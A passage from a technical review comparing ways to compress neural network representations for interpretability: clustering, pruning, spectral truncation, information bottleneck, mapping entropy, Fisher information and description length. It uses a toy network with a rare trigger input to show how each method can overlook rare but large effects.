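Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, give the clearest evidence that they can't. They trained small networks to compute two independent features from lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each feature had its own output, and the networks learned to compute both perfectly on new data.

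The two features were equally important for the output, but the easy one explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5 per cent (summarised in Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). On a plot of the top two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. The hard feature appeared only in later components. Because the hard feature has about a tenth of the variance, the readout weights along its direction have to be about three times as large to produce an equally large output, which is a mild version of the amplification in the four-neuron example.

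Part of the imbalance comes from learning order. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, though the easy feature still dominated. Another part arises because different neurons can compute a non-linear feature through different intermediate steps, which spreads its variance over many directions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern in its four inputs, the gap disappeared. A truncated spectrum may therefore contain only fragments of a hard feature.

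Similar biases appeared in convolutional networks and transformers, although some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or reversed them. The direction of the usual bias fits the kernel theory quite well, since both link strength to early learning, but early learning is a poor guide to importance once training has finished.

The bias also affects comparisons between networks. A standard method tabulates how similarly each network represents different inputs, then compares the tables. By this measure, a network trained on both features looked much like one trained on the easy feature alone. Some networks trained only on hard tasks even looked more similar to networks trained on easy tasks than to others trained on the same hard tasks. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that networks with the most similar representations don't necessarily compute the most similar functions.

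Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, report related evidence from language models, but for the singular values of weight matrices rather than the eigenvalues of kernels. Each singular value is the factor by which the matrix stretches one particular direction of its input. It doesn't depend on the data, so a small singular value may act on a large signal. A factor of 0.1 applied to activations of typical size 50 gives 5, whereas a factor of 2 applied to activations of size 1 gives only 2.

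Researchers sorted the singular values of each matrix in the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia into ten equal groups, then removed one group at a time from all matrices of the same type. Removing the largest values always did the most damage. But in the two matrices leading into and out of the neuron layers, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle. Training can shrink the singular values of non-square matrices like these as well as enlarge them, so an unusually small value may be something the network learned.

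Staats and colleagues also found that timing mattered when they trained BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth before this extra training had little effect on final accuracy, but removing it afterwards caused a sharp drop. They suggest, but didn't test, that compressing a model after safety training could erase some of that training in the same way.

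In one of their smaller experiments, they trained two image classifiers of the same size, one lazily and the other in the ordinary way, with feature learning. They then removed the smallest fifth of the singular values from the hidden layers. The ordinary network lost almost no accuracy, but the lazy one lost a lot. A lazy network's weight matrices remain almost random, so no part of their spectrum is clearly dispensable. Yet the theory for ranking kernel modes by eigenvalue is strongest for lazy networks. These findings are compatible because the kernel and the weight matrices have different spectra, but conclusions about one may not hold for the other.

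### Ranking modes by their contribution

A natural response to these failures is to rank the eigenmodes by c_k², their contribution to the output, instead of by strength. In the four-neuron example, the contributions are 1, 0 and 1, so the top two modes are a and 10r, which together reproduce the output exactly. For modular addition, this ranking would select the patterns in a + b even though 56 other modes are stronger.

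Ranking modes by their contribution to an output has the drawback that the ranking depends on the output chosen. Gemma-3-270M has 262,144 possible next tokens, each with its own set of contributions, and a mode that is negligible for one token may be essential for another. Ranking by eigenvalue instead gives a single list that an analyst can compute before deciding which behaviour to explain. This helps when the aim is to discover features rather than account for known ones.

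Weak modes are also harder to find. Storing all the gradients of a model with 100 million parameters, for 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, would take about 40,000 gigabytes. Lin avoids storing them by using Lanczos iteration, which approximates the strongest modes by repeatedly multiplying the kernel by a vector. This finds the top 25 modes with little computation, but an important weak mode could rank thousands of places lower.

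Rare inputs remain a problem, as they were for pruning. If the sample contains no trigger, neither ranking can detect the trigger mode. If it contains one, the mode consists almost entirely of that input, and an analyst could easily dismiss it as an outlier.

Finally, contributions are well defined only when the eigenvalues are distinct. Suppose we multiply the activation of h4 by 10 and divide its readout weight by 10. The network still computes the same function, but if the readout weights are the only parameters, the trigger's eigenvalue becomes 1, the same as b's. Any rotation of these two modes is then equally valid. If we choose b and 10r, they contribute 0 and 1. If we choose their sum and difference, each divided by √2, they each contribute 0.5, and dropping either one loses half of the trigger's effect.

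## Information-theoretic compression: keeping what distinguishes or predicts

Rescaling a neuron's activation changes kernel eigenvalues but not information-theoretic measures, which depend only on which states occur and how often. An analyst using these measures keeps the variables that carry the most information about a chosen target, and the choice of target largely determines the result.

### Entropy and mutual information

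The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = − sum over x of p(x) log2 p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each value. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The trigger r in the four-neuron example has only 0.081 bits, because anyone who always guesses "no trigger" will be right 99 per cent of the time.

The mutual information of X and Y is the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other:

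I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average entropy that X still has once we know Y. It is zero if the two variables are independent, and it can't exceed the entropy of either.

In the example, a, b and r determine the hidden state, so its entropy is 1 + 1 + 0.081 = 2.081 bits. The output y = a + 10r has 1.081 bits of entropy, 1 from a and 0.081 from r, although each contributes half of the output's mean square. The trigger r would still contribute 0.081 bits if its outgoing weight were 0.001 instead of 10. Counting bits therefore ignores the size of an effect, a drawback for anyone worried about rare but large errors.

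A compression can keep information about the full hidden state, about the output or a label, or about distant parts of the system. For the full state, the natural measure of loss is the entropy of the discarded variables given the kept ones. *Information Theory and Renormalization Group Flows* (Apenko, 2009) uses this measure for a step of renormalisation. If we keep h1 and h3, we lose 0.081 bits, because only r is unknown. If we keep h1 and h4, we lose b, which is 1 bit.

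For the output, the ranking reverses. Neurons h1 and h4 determine y exactly, while h1 and h3 provide only 1 of its 1.081 bits.

### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, makes the choice of target explicit. Given data X and a target Y, it looks for a summary T, computed from X and possibly some random noise, that maximises

I(T;Y) − β I(T;X).

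The first term rewards information about the target, and the second penalizes each bit the summary stores, with weight β. This weight is the scale parameter, since a larger β should give a coarser summary. Unlike clustering or pruning, the method doesn't require T to consist of groups of neurons or a subset of them.

*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that this works poorly when X determines Y. Let X be the hidden state of the four-neuron network and Y its output. Each bit of information about Y then requires exactly one stored bit. If β is the penalty per stored bit, the best summary for any β between 0 and 1 is Y itself, with a score of (1 − β) × 1.081. At β = 1, storing all of Y, part of it or nothing gives the same score of zero. Changing β therefore never gives the analyst a series of coarser descriptions.

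Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk fix this by changing the objective, for instance by squaring the storage term. In the example, a weight of 0.5 on the squared term then selects summaries that store exactly 1 bit. One such summary is a. Another gives y on a random 92.5 per cent of inputs and is blank on the rest. Both store 1 bit and provide 1 bit about the output, so the method rates them equally, even though only the first shows anything about how the network is organised.

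Their other objection is to the idea that successive layers of a network trade predictive information for compression. If a classifier makes almost no errors, every layer must still contain almost all the information about the label. The layers can therefore differ in how much other information they contain, but hardly at all in how well the label could be predicted from them.

These problems matter for interpretation because a network's output is normally a deterministic function of its hidden layer. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the problems persist in approximate form when the relation is nearly deterministic. They should be less severe if the target is a word sampled from a language model's predictions, since the hidden state then leaves the word uncertain.

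### Infinite information and what to do about it

A more basic difficulty is that the storage term can be infinite. If an input x is a real number and a neuron computes x/2, the activation determines x exactly, so their mutual information is infinite. The same is true of 2x. In practice, analysts often divide activations into bins to get a finite number, but that number depends on the bins and, unlike the true mutual information, can change when the activations are rescaled. For example, if x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the bins are 0.1 wide, the neuron that computes x/2 uses five bins and has 2.3 bits of information about x. The neuron that computes 2x uses twenty bins and has 4.3 bits, although both preserve x exactly.

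This mattered in a dispute over how networks learn. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that hidden layers first gain information about the label and then discard information about the input, and linked this compression to good performance on new data. *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe et al., 2018) argued that the compression came largely from the choice of non-linear function. The tanh function flattens out near −1 and +1, so as the weights grow, more activations fall into the outermost bins and the binned information drops. Networks with functions that don't flatten out at both ends generally did not show this drop, even when they performed well on new data.

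Using finite data doesn't fix the measurement. If a layer maps 1,024 inputs to 1,024 different activations, the sample information between input and activation is exactly 10 bits, so every layer that keeps the inputs distinct gets the same score.

The usual reply is to add noise. When both input and activation are continuous, Kolchinsky and colleagues recommend making the activations noisy or quantising them, so that the information is finite. Goldfeld and colleagues added noise in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and observed compression in some of the noisy networks. They attributed it to tight clustering of activations for inputs from the same class, and argued that the earlier binned measurements had tracked this clustering too.

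This is a reasonable defence of the measurements, but it changes what they mean. A fall in binned or noisy information shows that activations have moved closer together relative to the chosen bins or noise, a geometric change that an analyst could measure directly. The noise level is another scale parameter that the analyst must justify, for example by choosing noise just small enough to leave the output almost unchanged.

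The objection is weaker when the target is a label or another discrete variable, because I(T;Y) can't exceed the entropy of Y. But mutual information still measures everything an ideal observer could extract, including information that the rest of the network never uses, such as the full bit about b in the activation of h3.

### Information about distant parts

In physics, the system itself can supply the target. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, take a small block of a larger system and look for a summary of it that says as much as possible about the far surroundings. They call this quantity real-space mutual information. The procedure is as follows:

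1. Choose a block V, such as 2×2 spins.
2. Ignore a buffer zone around it, so that purely local correlations don't count.
3. Call everything beyond the buffer the environment E.
4. Find the summary H of V, with a fixed number of variables, that maximises I(H;E).

They trained a small network to do this on samples from the two-dimensional Ising model. With one summary variable per block, the network weighted the block's four spins equally, which is Kadanoff's block spin. Repeating the step on a 128×128 grid located the critical temperature to within 1 per cent.

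Their second test was harder, because the right coarse variables look nothing like the original ones. In the dimer model, links cover a grid so that every site belongs to exactly one link, and in theory the large-scale behaviour depends on quantities resembling local electric fields. The method found these fields without being given them in advance. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of strongly coupled spins, unconnected to the links or to other pairs. The method gave these spins zero weight, despite their regular, highly visible pattern. Networks trained in the standard way, to reproduce the distribution of the data, found different variables.

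This property is attractive for interpretation, since a method that keeps whatever varies most would probably have kept the pairs. The criterion is strict because of the distance involved. In the chain of spins with K = 1, neighbours share 0.47 bits, but spins ten steps apart have a correlation of 0.066 and share only 0.003 bits, so almost everything about a spin is irrelevant to its distant surroundings.

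Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, connect this to the physicist's idea of relevance. They apply the information bottleneck with the block as X and the environment as Y. When the penalty on stored information is above a threshold, the best summary stores nothing. Just below the threshold it begins to store one feature, and it adds others one at a time as the penalty falls further. They prove that, when a wide buffer separates the block from the environment, the summary depends on the block only through the pattern whose correlations fade most slowly with distance, which is the most relevant pattern in the sense of renormalisation. In the Ising model this pattern is the magnetisation, and numerical solutions closely matched the predicted threshold.

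For the chain, the threshold penalty per stored bit is the square of the correlation across the gap. At ten steps it is 0.0043, so a stored bit can provide at most 0.0043 bits about the distant spins. Because the relation between block and environment is noisy, varying the penalty controls how much information the summary keeps, which it did not do for a deterministic network. Real-space mutual information corresponds to letting the penalty go to zero while limiting the size of the summary.

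The proof applies to systems with short-range interactions that a field theory can describe. A fully connected layer has no distances, so an analyst must choose what counts as far away. If we treat the other neurons in the layer as the environment, h1 carries 1 bit about them because of its duplicate h2, while h3 and h4 carry none, so the criterion would keep a and discard the trigger. Duplication makes a neuron relevant under this criterion, though dispensable for pruning, because a neuron can carry information about the rest of the system only if that information is also present elsewhere.

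In a language model, a more natural choice could be to take the activations at one word as the block and a passage several hundred words later as the environment. The criterion would then presumably favour topic or speaker over the grammar of a single word. It would still miss a trigger that affects only the next word.

### Mapping entropy

Mele and colleagues developed a criterion that needs no target, labels or gradients. It chooses which neurons to keep from the patterns of activation in the hidden layer alone:

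1. For each input, record only the sign of every neuron's activation. This gives a pattern φ of −1s and +1s.
2. Let p(φ) be the share of inputs that produce each pattern.
3. Keep a subset of the neurons. Patterns that differ only in the dropped neurons merge into one reduced state, whose probability is the sum of theirs.
4. Spread the probability of each reduced state evenly over the patterns compatible with it, which gives a rebuilt distribution p̄(φ).
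5. Compute the mapping entropy, which is the divergence between the two distributions:

S_map = sum over φ of p(φ) log [p(φ) / p̄(φ)].

The best subset of a given size is the one with the lowest value. Taking signs avoids an arbitrary choice of bins, but treats activations of 0.01 and 5 as the same. It also requires care with neurons that are never negative, such as h4, whose activation is 0 or 1. Below, 0 counts as −1, because otherwise the trigger would disappear before selection began.

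The ranking depends on what "compatible" means. It could include every possible combination of signs or only those that occur in the data. Mele and colleagues define their states as the patterns observed over the dataset, which suggests the second reading, but they don't explicitly rule out the first. In the four-neuron example, 16 sign patterns are possible and 8 occur, because h1 and h2 always agree. The two readings give these results, in bits:

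| Neurons kept | Information about hidden state | Information about output | Mapping entropy, occurring patterns | Mapping entropy, all patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2 | 1 | 1 | 0.919 | 0.919 |
| h1, h3 | 2 | 1 | 0.919 | 1.919 |
| h1, h4 | 1.081 | 1.081 | 0 | 1 |
| h3, h4 | 1.081 | 0.081 | 0 | 1 |

When only patterns that occur are counted, mapping entropy ranks keeping h1 and h4 above keeping h1 and h3, the opposite of the ranking by information about the hidden state. Dropping h3 loses one bit, but b is equally likely to be −1 or +1, so spreading the probability evenly recovers the correct frequencies. Dropping h4 loses only 0.081 bits, but spreading the probability evenly makes the trigger appear on half of the inputs instead of 1 per cent. If all patterns are counted, mapping entropy ranks keeping the duplicates h1 and h2 highest.

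So a low mapping entropy doesn't mean that the reduced state identifies the full one. Rearranging the formula makes its preference clearer. If N patterns occur, then

S_map = log2 N − H(φ) − D,

where D is the divergence of the reduced states' actual frequencies from the frequencies they would have if all N patterns were equally common. The first two terms are the same for every subset, so the method maximises D. It favours neurons that separate common patterns from rare ones. This is why it keeps the trigger, and also why it can't choose between h1 and h3 as its partner.

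The first tests used pairs of networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher had two hidden neurons that responded to perpendicular directions of a random input, and the student had ten hidden neurons to reproduce the teacher's output. In a version that Mele and colleagues built by hand, five student neurons corresponded to each teacher neuron, with an adjustable mismatch between them.

With no mismatch, the best pair of neurons contained one from each group. In a larger case with 25 students and five teachers, the best five neurons also included one from each group. These selections appear to recover the teacher, but the formula favours them only narrowly. With exact copies and two teachers, only four patterns occur, each on about a quarter of the inputs. Even spreading is then almost exactly right for any subset, so in a very large sample every choice would have a mapping entropy of zero.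 The balanced pair scored best only because of small chance differences in the pattern frequencies. The result also supports the reading that only occurring patterns are counted, because counting all 1,024 would strongly favour two copies of the same neuron.

Trained students were nearly copies, with an average mismatch of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the smaller case. The selection now became evenly balanced across the teacher neurons only when it included four of the 10 neurons in the smaller case and 15 of the 25 in the larger one. The function does not require selections of these sizes, because at such a small mismatch, one neuron from each group with a rescaled outgoing weight would reproduce the output almost perfectly.

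Mele and colleagues interpret the extra neurons as a measure of remaining variability in the hidden layer. The rearranged formula explains them more specifically. At a mismatch of 0.04, two constructed near-copies have opposite signs on about 2 per cent of inputs. Keeping both shows when they disagree, which separates rare patterns from common ones. Keeping two from each group does this for both groups. The method can't distinguish a rare pattern that reflects an important trigger from one that reflects a slight disagreement between near-copies.

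### Two populations that can each do the task

In a second experiment, a classifier with 30 hidden neurons learned to distinguish rows of 50 numbers that varied smoothly from rows that varied more rapidly. Training divided the hidden neurons into 15 "localised" ones, with weights concentrated on a few neighbouring inputs, and 15 "oscillatory" ones, with weights that alternated in sign across the row. Either group alone kept the outputs for the two classes clearly separated.

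Mele and colleagues found that the selection usually favoured one population, and that its preference changed during training. After 100 passes through the data, it chose localised neurons almost exclusively. After 1,000 passes, it still did so for very small subsets, but at six or seven neurons the localised share had already fallen below half, and from about ten neurons onwards nearly all the chosen neurons were oscillatory. For subsets of 15, the mapping entropies were:

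| Passes through the data | All localised neurons | All oscillatory neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| About 200 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.31 to 0.33 |

There are about 155 million ways to choose 15 neurons from 30, so the search could have produced the switch by chance. To check this, the researchers estimated how many subsets have each value of mapping entropy and each number of localised neurons. The lowest mapping entropies lay near the two pure populations, and the minimum moved from one to the other during training.

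The method therefore detects a real division in the layer, but the selected neurons alone could mislead an analyst. The localised neurons, like the oscillatory ones, separate the classes and contribute to the full network's output. An analyst who saw only a selection of 15 oscillatory neurons at the end of training might conclude that the localised neurons are unimportant and that the network classifies its inputs by oscillatory patterns.

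Before testing the reduced networks, Mele and colleagues also refitted the output bias, a single constant added to the output, and left the remaining neurons unchanged. The two populations shift the output in different directions, so removing neurons moves the outputs of both classes relative to the decision threshold at zero. Without the refitted bias, the network would put almost every input in the same class, and accuracy would be close to 0.5.

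This is a fair way to test whether the chosen neurons contain enough information to classify the inputs. It doesn't show that they can replace the full layer without further changes. Refitting the bias also requires labels, although selecting the neurons does not.

After refitting, the selected subsets were usually more accurate than most random subsets of the same size. The advantage was clearest at eight and 12 neurons and had almost vanished at 22. A similar network that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s at random positions gave similar results, with a clear advantage between three and 12 neurons. The researchers compared their method only with random selection, not with scores that use weights, gradients or labels. The results show that activation patterns contain useful information about which neurons to keep, but not that mapping entropy selects neurons better than an ordinary pruning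 score would.

It may also be hard to use on wide layers. Thirty neurons have about a billion possible sign patterns, and a layer with thousands of neurons will often produce a different pattern for every input. If every pattern occurs exactly once, even spreading always rebuilds the distribution perfectly, so every subset has a mapping entropy of zero. Collecting more data helps only if patterns repeat. For a large language model, an analyst would probably have to group similar patterns first, which requires choosing a similarity measure, as in clustering.

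### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much a small change in the parameters changes the network's predictions, treated as probabilities. For parameters θi and θj,

F_ij = average of (∂ log p/∂θi) × (∂ log p/∂θj),

where p is the probability the network gives to an outcome. A small change δ in the parameters then shifts the predictions by a divergence of about ½ × sum over i and j of F_ij δi δj. Directions in parameter space with large eigenvalues of F are called stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are called sloppy.

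*Bayesian Renormalization* (Berman, Klinger and Stapleton, 2023) uses this to define a scale for systems with no physical distances. In Bayesian inference, each new observation narrows the range of plausible parameter values. After T observations, the uncertainty in a direction with eigenvalue λ is about 1/√(Tλ). Removing data reverses this process, and the sloppiest directions become uncertain first. Two networks that differ only in those directions are then practically indistinguishable, like two physical theories that differ only at distances too small to measure.

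They applied the idea to a small linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and reported that the method ordered the parameters by importance. Such a network is a favourable case because it has exactly sloppy directions. For example, doubling all the weights into its middle layer and halving all the weights out of it leaves its output unchanged.

In the four-neuron example, suppose the observed output is y plus noise with variance 1, and the outgoing weights are the only parameters. Then F_ij is the average of h_i h_j. The eigenvalues of F are 18, 1, 0.01 and 0, and the nonzero ones match those of the tangent kernel. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the difference between the weights of h1 and h2, which no amount of data could determine because the output depends only on their sum. Removing that direction combines the duplicate neurons, which is what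 we want.

The next sloppiest direction is the weight of h4. With 100 observations, its uncertainty is about 1, ten times that of the useless weight of h3. But the weight itself is 10, so removing it is not a small change. To estimate the cost of deletion, we have to multiply by the squared weight:

| Neuron | Fisher information of outgoing weight | Outgoing weight | Cost of deletion, ½ F w² |
|---|---|---|---|
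| h1 | 9 | 1/6 | 0.125 |
| h2 | 9 | 1/6 | 0.125 |
| h3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h4 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 |

The last column ranks the neurons the way Optimal Brain Damage does. "Pruning by Fisher information" can refer to either column of scores, and here the two columns put h3 and h4 in opposite orders for deletion. Berman and colleagues describe sloppy parameters as ones that affect the output only weakly. That is true when the parameters are adjusted slightly, but not always when they are deleted.

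Fisher pruning also did worse than magnitude pruning when Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared them in *Grokking vs. Learning*. They trained networks on addition modulo 113 and on classifying snapshots of the Ising model as ordered or disordered. The researchers call the result puzzling, since Fisher values were distributed more unequally across the weights than magnitudes were, which suggested that they would identify the important weights more sharply. They used only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, because the full matrix for the addition network's 174,193 parameters would have about 30 billion entries. Fisher pruning may have done worse partly because the diagonal misses relations such as the one between h1 and h2, or because, without the squared weight, it can misjudge parameters like that of h4.

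Manning-Coe and colleagues got their best result with magnitude pruning. By starting from smaller weights and penalising large ones more strongly, they trained a version of the addition network that needed only 5 per cent of its weights to reach 95 per cent accuracy. With larger starting weights, a network needed about 32 per cent. Each neuron in the addition network normally specialises in one of the sine and cosine frequencies, but this specialisation almost disappeared in the most compressible networks, which made them harder to describe in the terms researchers already understood.

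### Description length

Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to state it and to correct its mistakes on the data. Omitting a mechanism makes an explanation shorter but leaves more to correct.

The four-neuron network can be described as "y = a" or "y = a + 10r". The first description is wrong whenever the trigger appears, and recording which inputs are exceptions takes about 0.081 bits per input. If describing the trigger's contribution takes 16 bits, leaving it out gives a shorter total for 100 inputs, where the corrections take about 8 bits, but a longer total for 1,000 inputs, where they take about 81 bits. The totals are equal at about 200 inputs.

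This gives a principled reason to include more detail as the data grow, but the result depends on the coding scheme. If each weight takes 32 bits instead of 16, the break-even point doubles. A scheme that names neurons will also favour different explanations from one that names frequencies. The corrections here count exceptions regardless of size, so an analyst who cares about large errors has to build error size into the coding scheme.

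Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) apply the principle to a network's parameters in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the full set of parameters into components, each intended to implement one mechanism. Training the components involves three goals:

- The components should add up to the original parameters.
- On any one input, a few components should be enough to reproduce the network's output.
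- Each component should be simple, which in practice means that its weight matrices have low rank and so read from and write to few directions.

A component can spread over many neurons, and several components can share a neuron, so the method doesn't depend on neurons being the right units. It recovered components close to the true ones in small networks with known mechanisms, including one with superposition.

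The four-neuron network has natural components for a, b and r. The component for a is needed on every input and the one for r on only 1 per cent of them, so the average number in use is 1.01. Keeping a rare mechanism therefore adds little to the average, whereas keeping h4 takes up one of the two places if only two neurons can be kept. The component for b is never needed to reproduce the output, but it must still appear in the sum because the weight from b to h3 is one of the original parameters.

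The original method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) instead divides each weight matrix into pieces that each read from one input direction and write to one output direction. A learned function estimates how important each piece is on a given input. During training, the method scales down the pieces with low estimated importance by random amounts and requires the output to stay nearly the same.

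The random reductions guard against the cancelling deletions that can mislead circuit pruning, because reducing two such pieces by different amounts will usually change the output. They protect only against combinations they are likely to produce, and only on inputs in the training data. If the trigger never appears in that data, the method can treat the trigger's component as unimportant everywhere without penalty.

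## Where the four methods agree and where they conflict

The four methods differ in what they treat as a unit and in what they count as important:

| Method | Units | Scale parameter | Relevance criterion | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Groups of neurons | Number of groups | Similarity of activations, weights or effects | Similar neurons can stand in for one another |
| Pruning | Single neurons, connections or weights | Number kept | Damage from removal, measured or estimated | Importance belongs to single units and roughly adds up |
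| Spectral truncation | Patterns over inputs | Number of modes kept | Eigenvalue | The network relies on its strongest patterns |
| Information-theoretic compression | Any summary of the activations | Penalty per stored bit, or size of the summary | Information about a chosen target | The target is the right one, and bits measure importance |

Some of these methods become equivalent under certain conditions, but outside those conditions, two of them can lead to opposite decisions about the same neuron.

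### Groups and principal components

*K-means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis* (Ding and He, 2004) proves that principal components solve a relaxed version of the k-means problem, in which group membership doesn't have to be all or nothing.

To apply this to neurons, treat each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its activations on all the inputs. K-means looks for the k groups with the smallest total squared distance between neurons and their group's average. That total can be rewritten as

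(sum of the neurons' mean squares) − (sum over groups of uᵀGu),

where G_ij is the average of h_i h_j. Each group of m neurons has its own list u, with an entry of 1/√m for every member and 0 for every other neuron. These lists have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If we allow any lists with those two properties, the best choice is the top k eigenvectors of G, which are the principal components when nobody subtracts the means first. Relaxing a problem can only lower its minimum, so the error of k-means is never below the total mean square minus the k largest eigenvalues.

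In the four-neuron example, the total is 19.01 and the eigenvalues are 18, 1, 0.01 and 0. With three groups the bound is 0, and {h1, h2}, {h3}, {h4} reaches it. With two groups the bound is 0.01, because the top two components lose only the trigger. The best two groups, {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}, have an error of 0.505, because k-means must assign h4 to a group and averaging it with h3 distorts both.

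Clustering and spectral truncation match exactly only if the leading eigenvectors can be rotated so that each is constant within one group and zero elsewhere. The proof also assumes that clustering uses squared distances between activations, so it doesn't cover grouping by effect on the output.

*An Approach to Variable Clustering* (2025) compares clustering with spectral truncation on the same data. It calculates each cluster's share of a principal component by adding up the absolute values of its members' entries in that component, called loadings, and dividing by the total for all clusters. In the example, the cluster {h3, h4} has a share of 1 in both the second and the third component, which correctly shows that it combines two independent patterns. But the measure favours large clusters. If one cluster has 100 neurons with loadings of 0.05 each and another has a single neuron with a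 loading of 0.87, the large cluster's share is 85 per cent, although it accounts for only a quarter of the sum of squared loadings.

Spectral clustering uses the same kind of relaxation for the normalised cut and derives the groups from eigenvectors. Filan and colleagues compute those eigenvectors from a graph of the weights alone, without data, so they need not resemble the eigenvectors of any kernel. In the example, the trigger's path contains the heaviest edge in the graph, but its mode is the weakest in the activation kernel.

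### Kernel modes and Fisher information

Let J be a table with a row for each input and a column for each parameter, where each entry is the derivative of the output with respect to that parameter. JJᵀ compares inputs and is the tangent kernel. JᵀJ compares parameters. The two have the same non-zero eigenvalues, a fact that *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post by an individual researcher, uses to describe each mode in terms of both inputs and weights. The proof takes one line. If JJᵀu = λu, then

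JᵀJ(Jᵀu) = Jᵀ(JJᵀu) = λ(Jᵀu),

so every pattern u over the inputs has a partner Jᵀu, a direction in parameter space, with the same eigenvalue. In the four-neuron example, with readout weights as the parameters, the partner of the pattern a is an equal change to the weights of h1 and h2. A step of length 0.1 in that direction changes the output by 0.1 × √18 × a, or about 0.42a.

Squared loss corresponds to Gaussian noise of equal variance on every output. The Fisher matrix is then JᵀJ divided by the number of inputs and by that variance, so its sloppy directions correspond to the tangent kernel's weak modes. This is why the Fisher eigenvalues in the previous section matched those of the kernel.

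The eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix match those of a tangent kernel only when both are computed from the same inputs and parameters, and the loss determines which kernel matches. For a yes-or-no classifier that gives one answer probability p, the Fisher matrix weights each input by p(1 − p). This weight is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99 per cent sure, so the confident prediction counts about 25 times less. The eigenvalues then match those of a tangent kernel with the same weighting, not the ordinary one.

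The link also applies to directions, but pruning usually deletes single weights. It also usually uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so it misses the relation between duplicates such as h1 and h2.

### The information bottleneck with Gaussian variables

The information bottleneck is hard to solve in general. *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* explains that researchers long developed it mainly for variables with few possible values and for jointly Gaussian ones. *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) showed that the solution in the Gaussian case is a kind of spectral truncation.

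Let X be the activations and Y the target. The best summary is a set of weighted sums of X plus noise. Canonical correlation analysis finds the directions for these sums by looking for weighted sums of X and of Y that correlate as strongly as possible. As in the work of Gordon and colleagues, the directions enter the summary one at a time as the penalty per stored bit falls. Each direction enters when the penalty reaches ρ², where ρ is its correlation with its counterpart in Y. Its weight then grows smoothly from zero, whereas ordinary truncation either keeps a mode in full or drops it.

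The bottleneck ranks directions by how well they predict the target, regardless of their variance. Suppose one activation has variance 100 and a correlation of 0.1 with its part of the target, while another has variance 0.01 and a correlation of 0.9. Principal component analysis keeps the first, which provides at most 0.007 bits about the target. The bottleneck ranks the second higher because it can provide 1.2 bits. At a penalty of 0.5, the bottleneck stores 1.05 bits of the second activation, which provide 0.70 bits about the target.

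The two rankings agree if the target is a copy of the activations with equal noise added in every direction. For noise of variance σ² and a mode of variance s, the squared correlation is then

ρ² = s/(s + σ²),

which rises with s. This has the same form as the fraction of a mode that kernel regression learns. Ranking modes by strength therefore amounts to choosing everything in the layer, seen through uniform noise, as the target.

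Ngampruetikorn and Schwab (2023), in *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, replaced mutual information with other measures of dependence and found similar transitions, so the stepwise behaviour isn't specific to mutual information. However, it does depend on noise. If the output is an exact linear function of the activations, every direction the output uses has a correlation of 1, and all of them enter together at a penalty of 1. This is the Gaussian version of the problem Kolchinsky and colleagues found. Even with noise, a network with a single output has only one such direction, the readout itself.

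The Gaussian assumption also fits rare behaviour poorly. The solution uses only variances and covariances, so it can't distinguish the trigger from a small, always-present signal with the same variance.

### Rotating and rescaling neurons

We can also compare the methods by rewriting the four-neuron network in different coordinates without changing its output. A score that changes when we do this depends partly on how we describe the function.

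We can rotate h3 and h4 by 45 degrees, which replaces them with

h3′ = (h3 + h4)/√2 and h4′ = (h4 − h3)/√2.

The readout weights change from 0 and 10 to 7.07 each, and the output is still a + 10r. Multiplying the activation of h4 by 100 in the original network and dividing its readout weight by 100 also leaves the output unchanged.

| Quantity | Original | h3 and h4 rotated | h4 rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
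| Cost of setting the third neuron to zero | 0 | 25.25 | 0 |
| Cost of setting the fourth neuron to zero | 1 | 25.25 | 1 |
| Non-zero eigenvalues (readout weights only) | 18, 1, 0.01 | 18, 1, 0.01 | 100, 18, 1 |
| Best two groups by activation distance | {h1, h2}, {h3, h4} | {h1, h2}, {h3′, h4′} | {h1, h2, h3}, {h4} |
| Error after merging those groups | 25.25 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Bits about the output in the third neuron | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
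| Bits about the output in the whole layer | 1.081 | 1.081 | 1.081 |

Rotation makes the ablation errors almost meaningless. The two rotated neurons each contain half of b with opposite signs, so b cancels in their sum. Setting h3′ to zero breaks this cancellation and changes the output by 5(b + r), which makes the useless variable b seem important. Deleting either neuron alone gives an error of 25.25, but deleting both gives an error of only 1.

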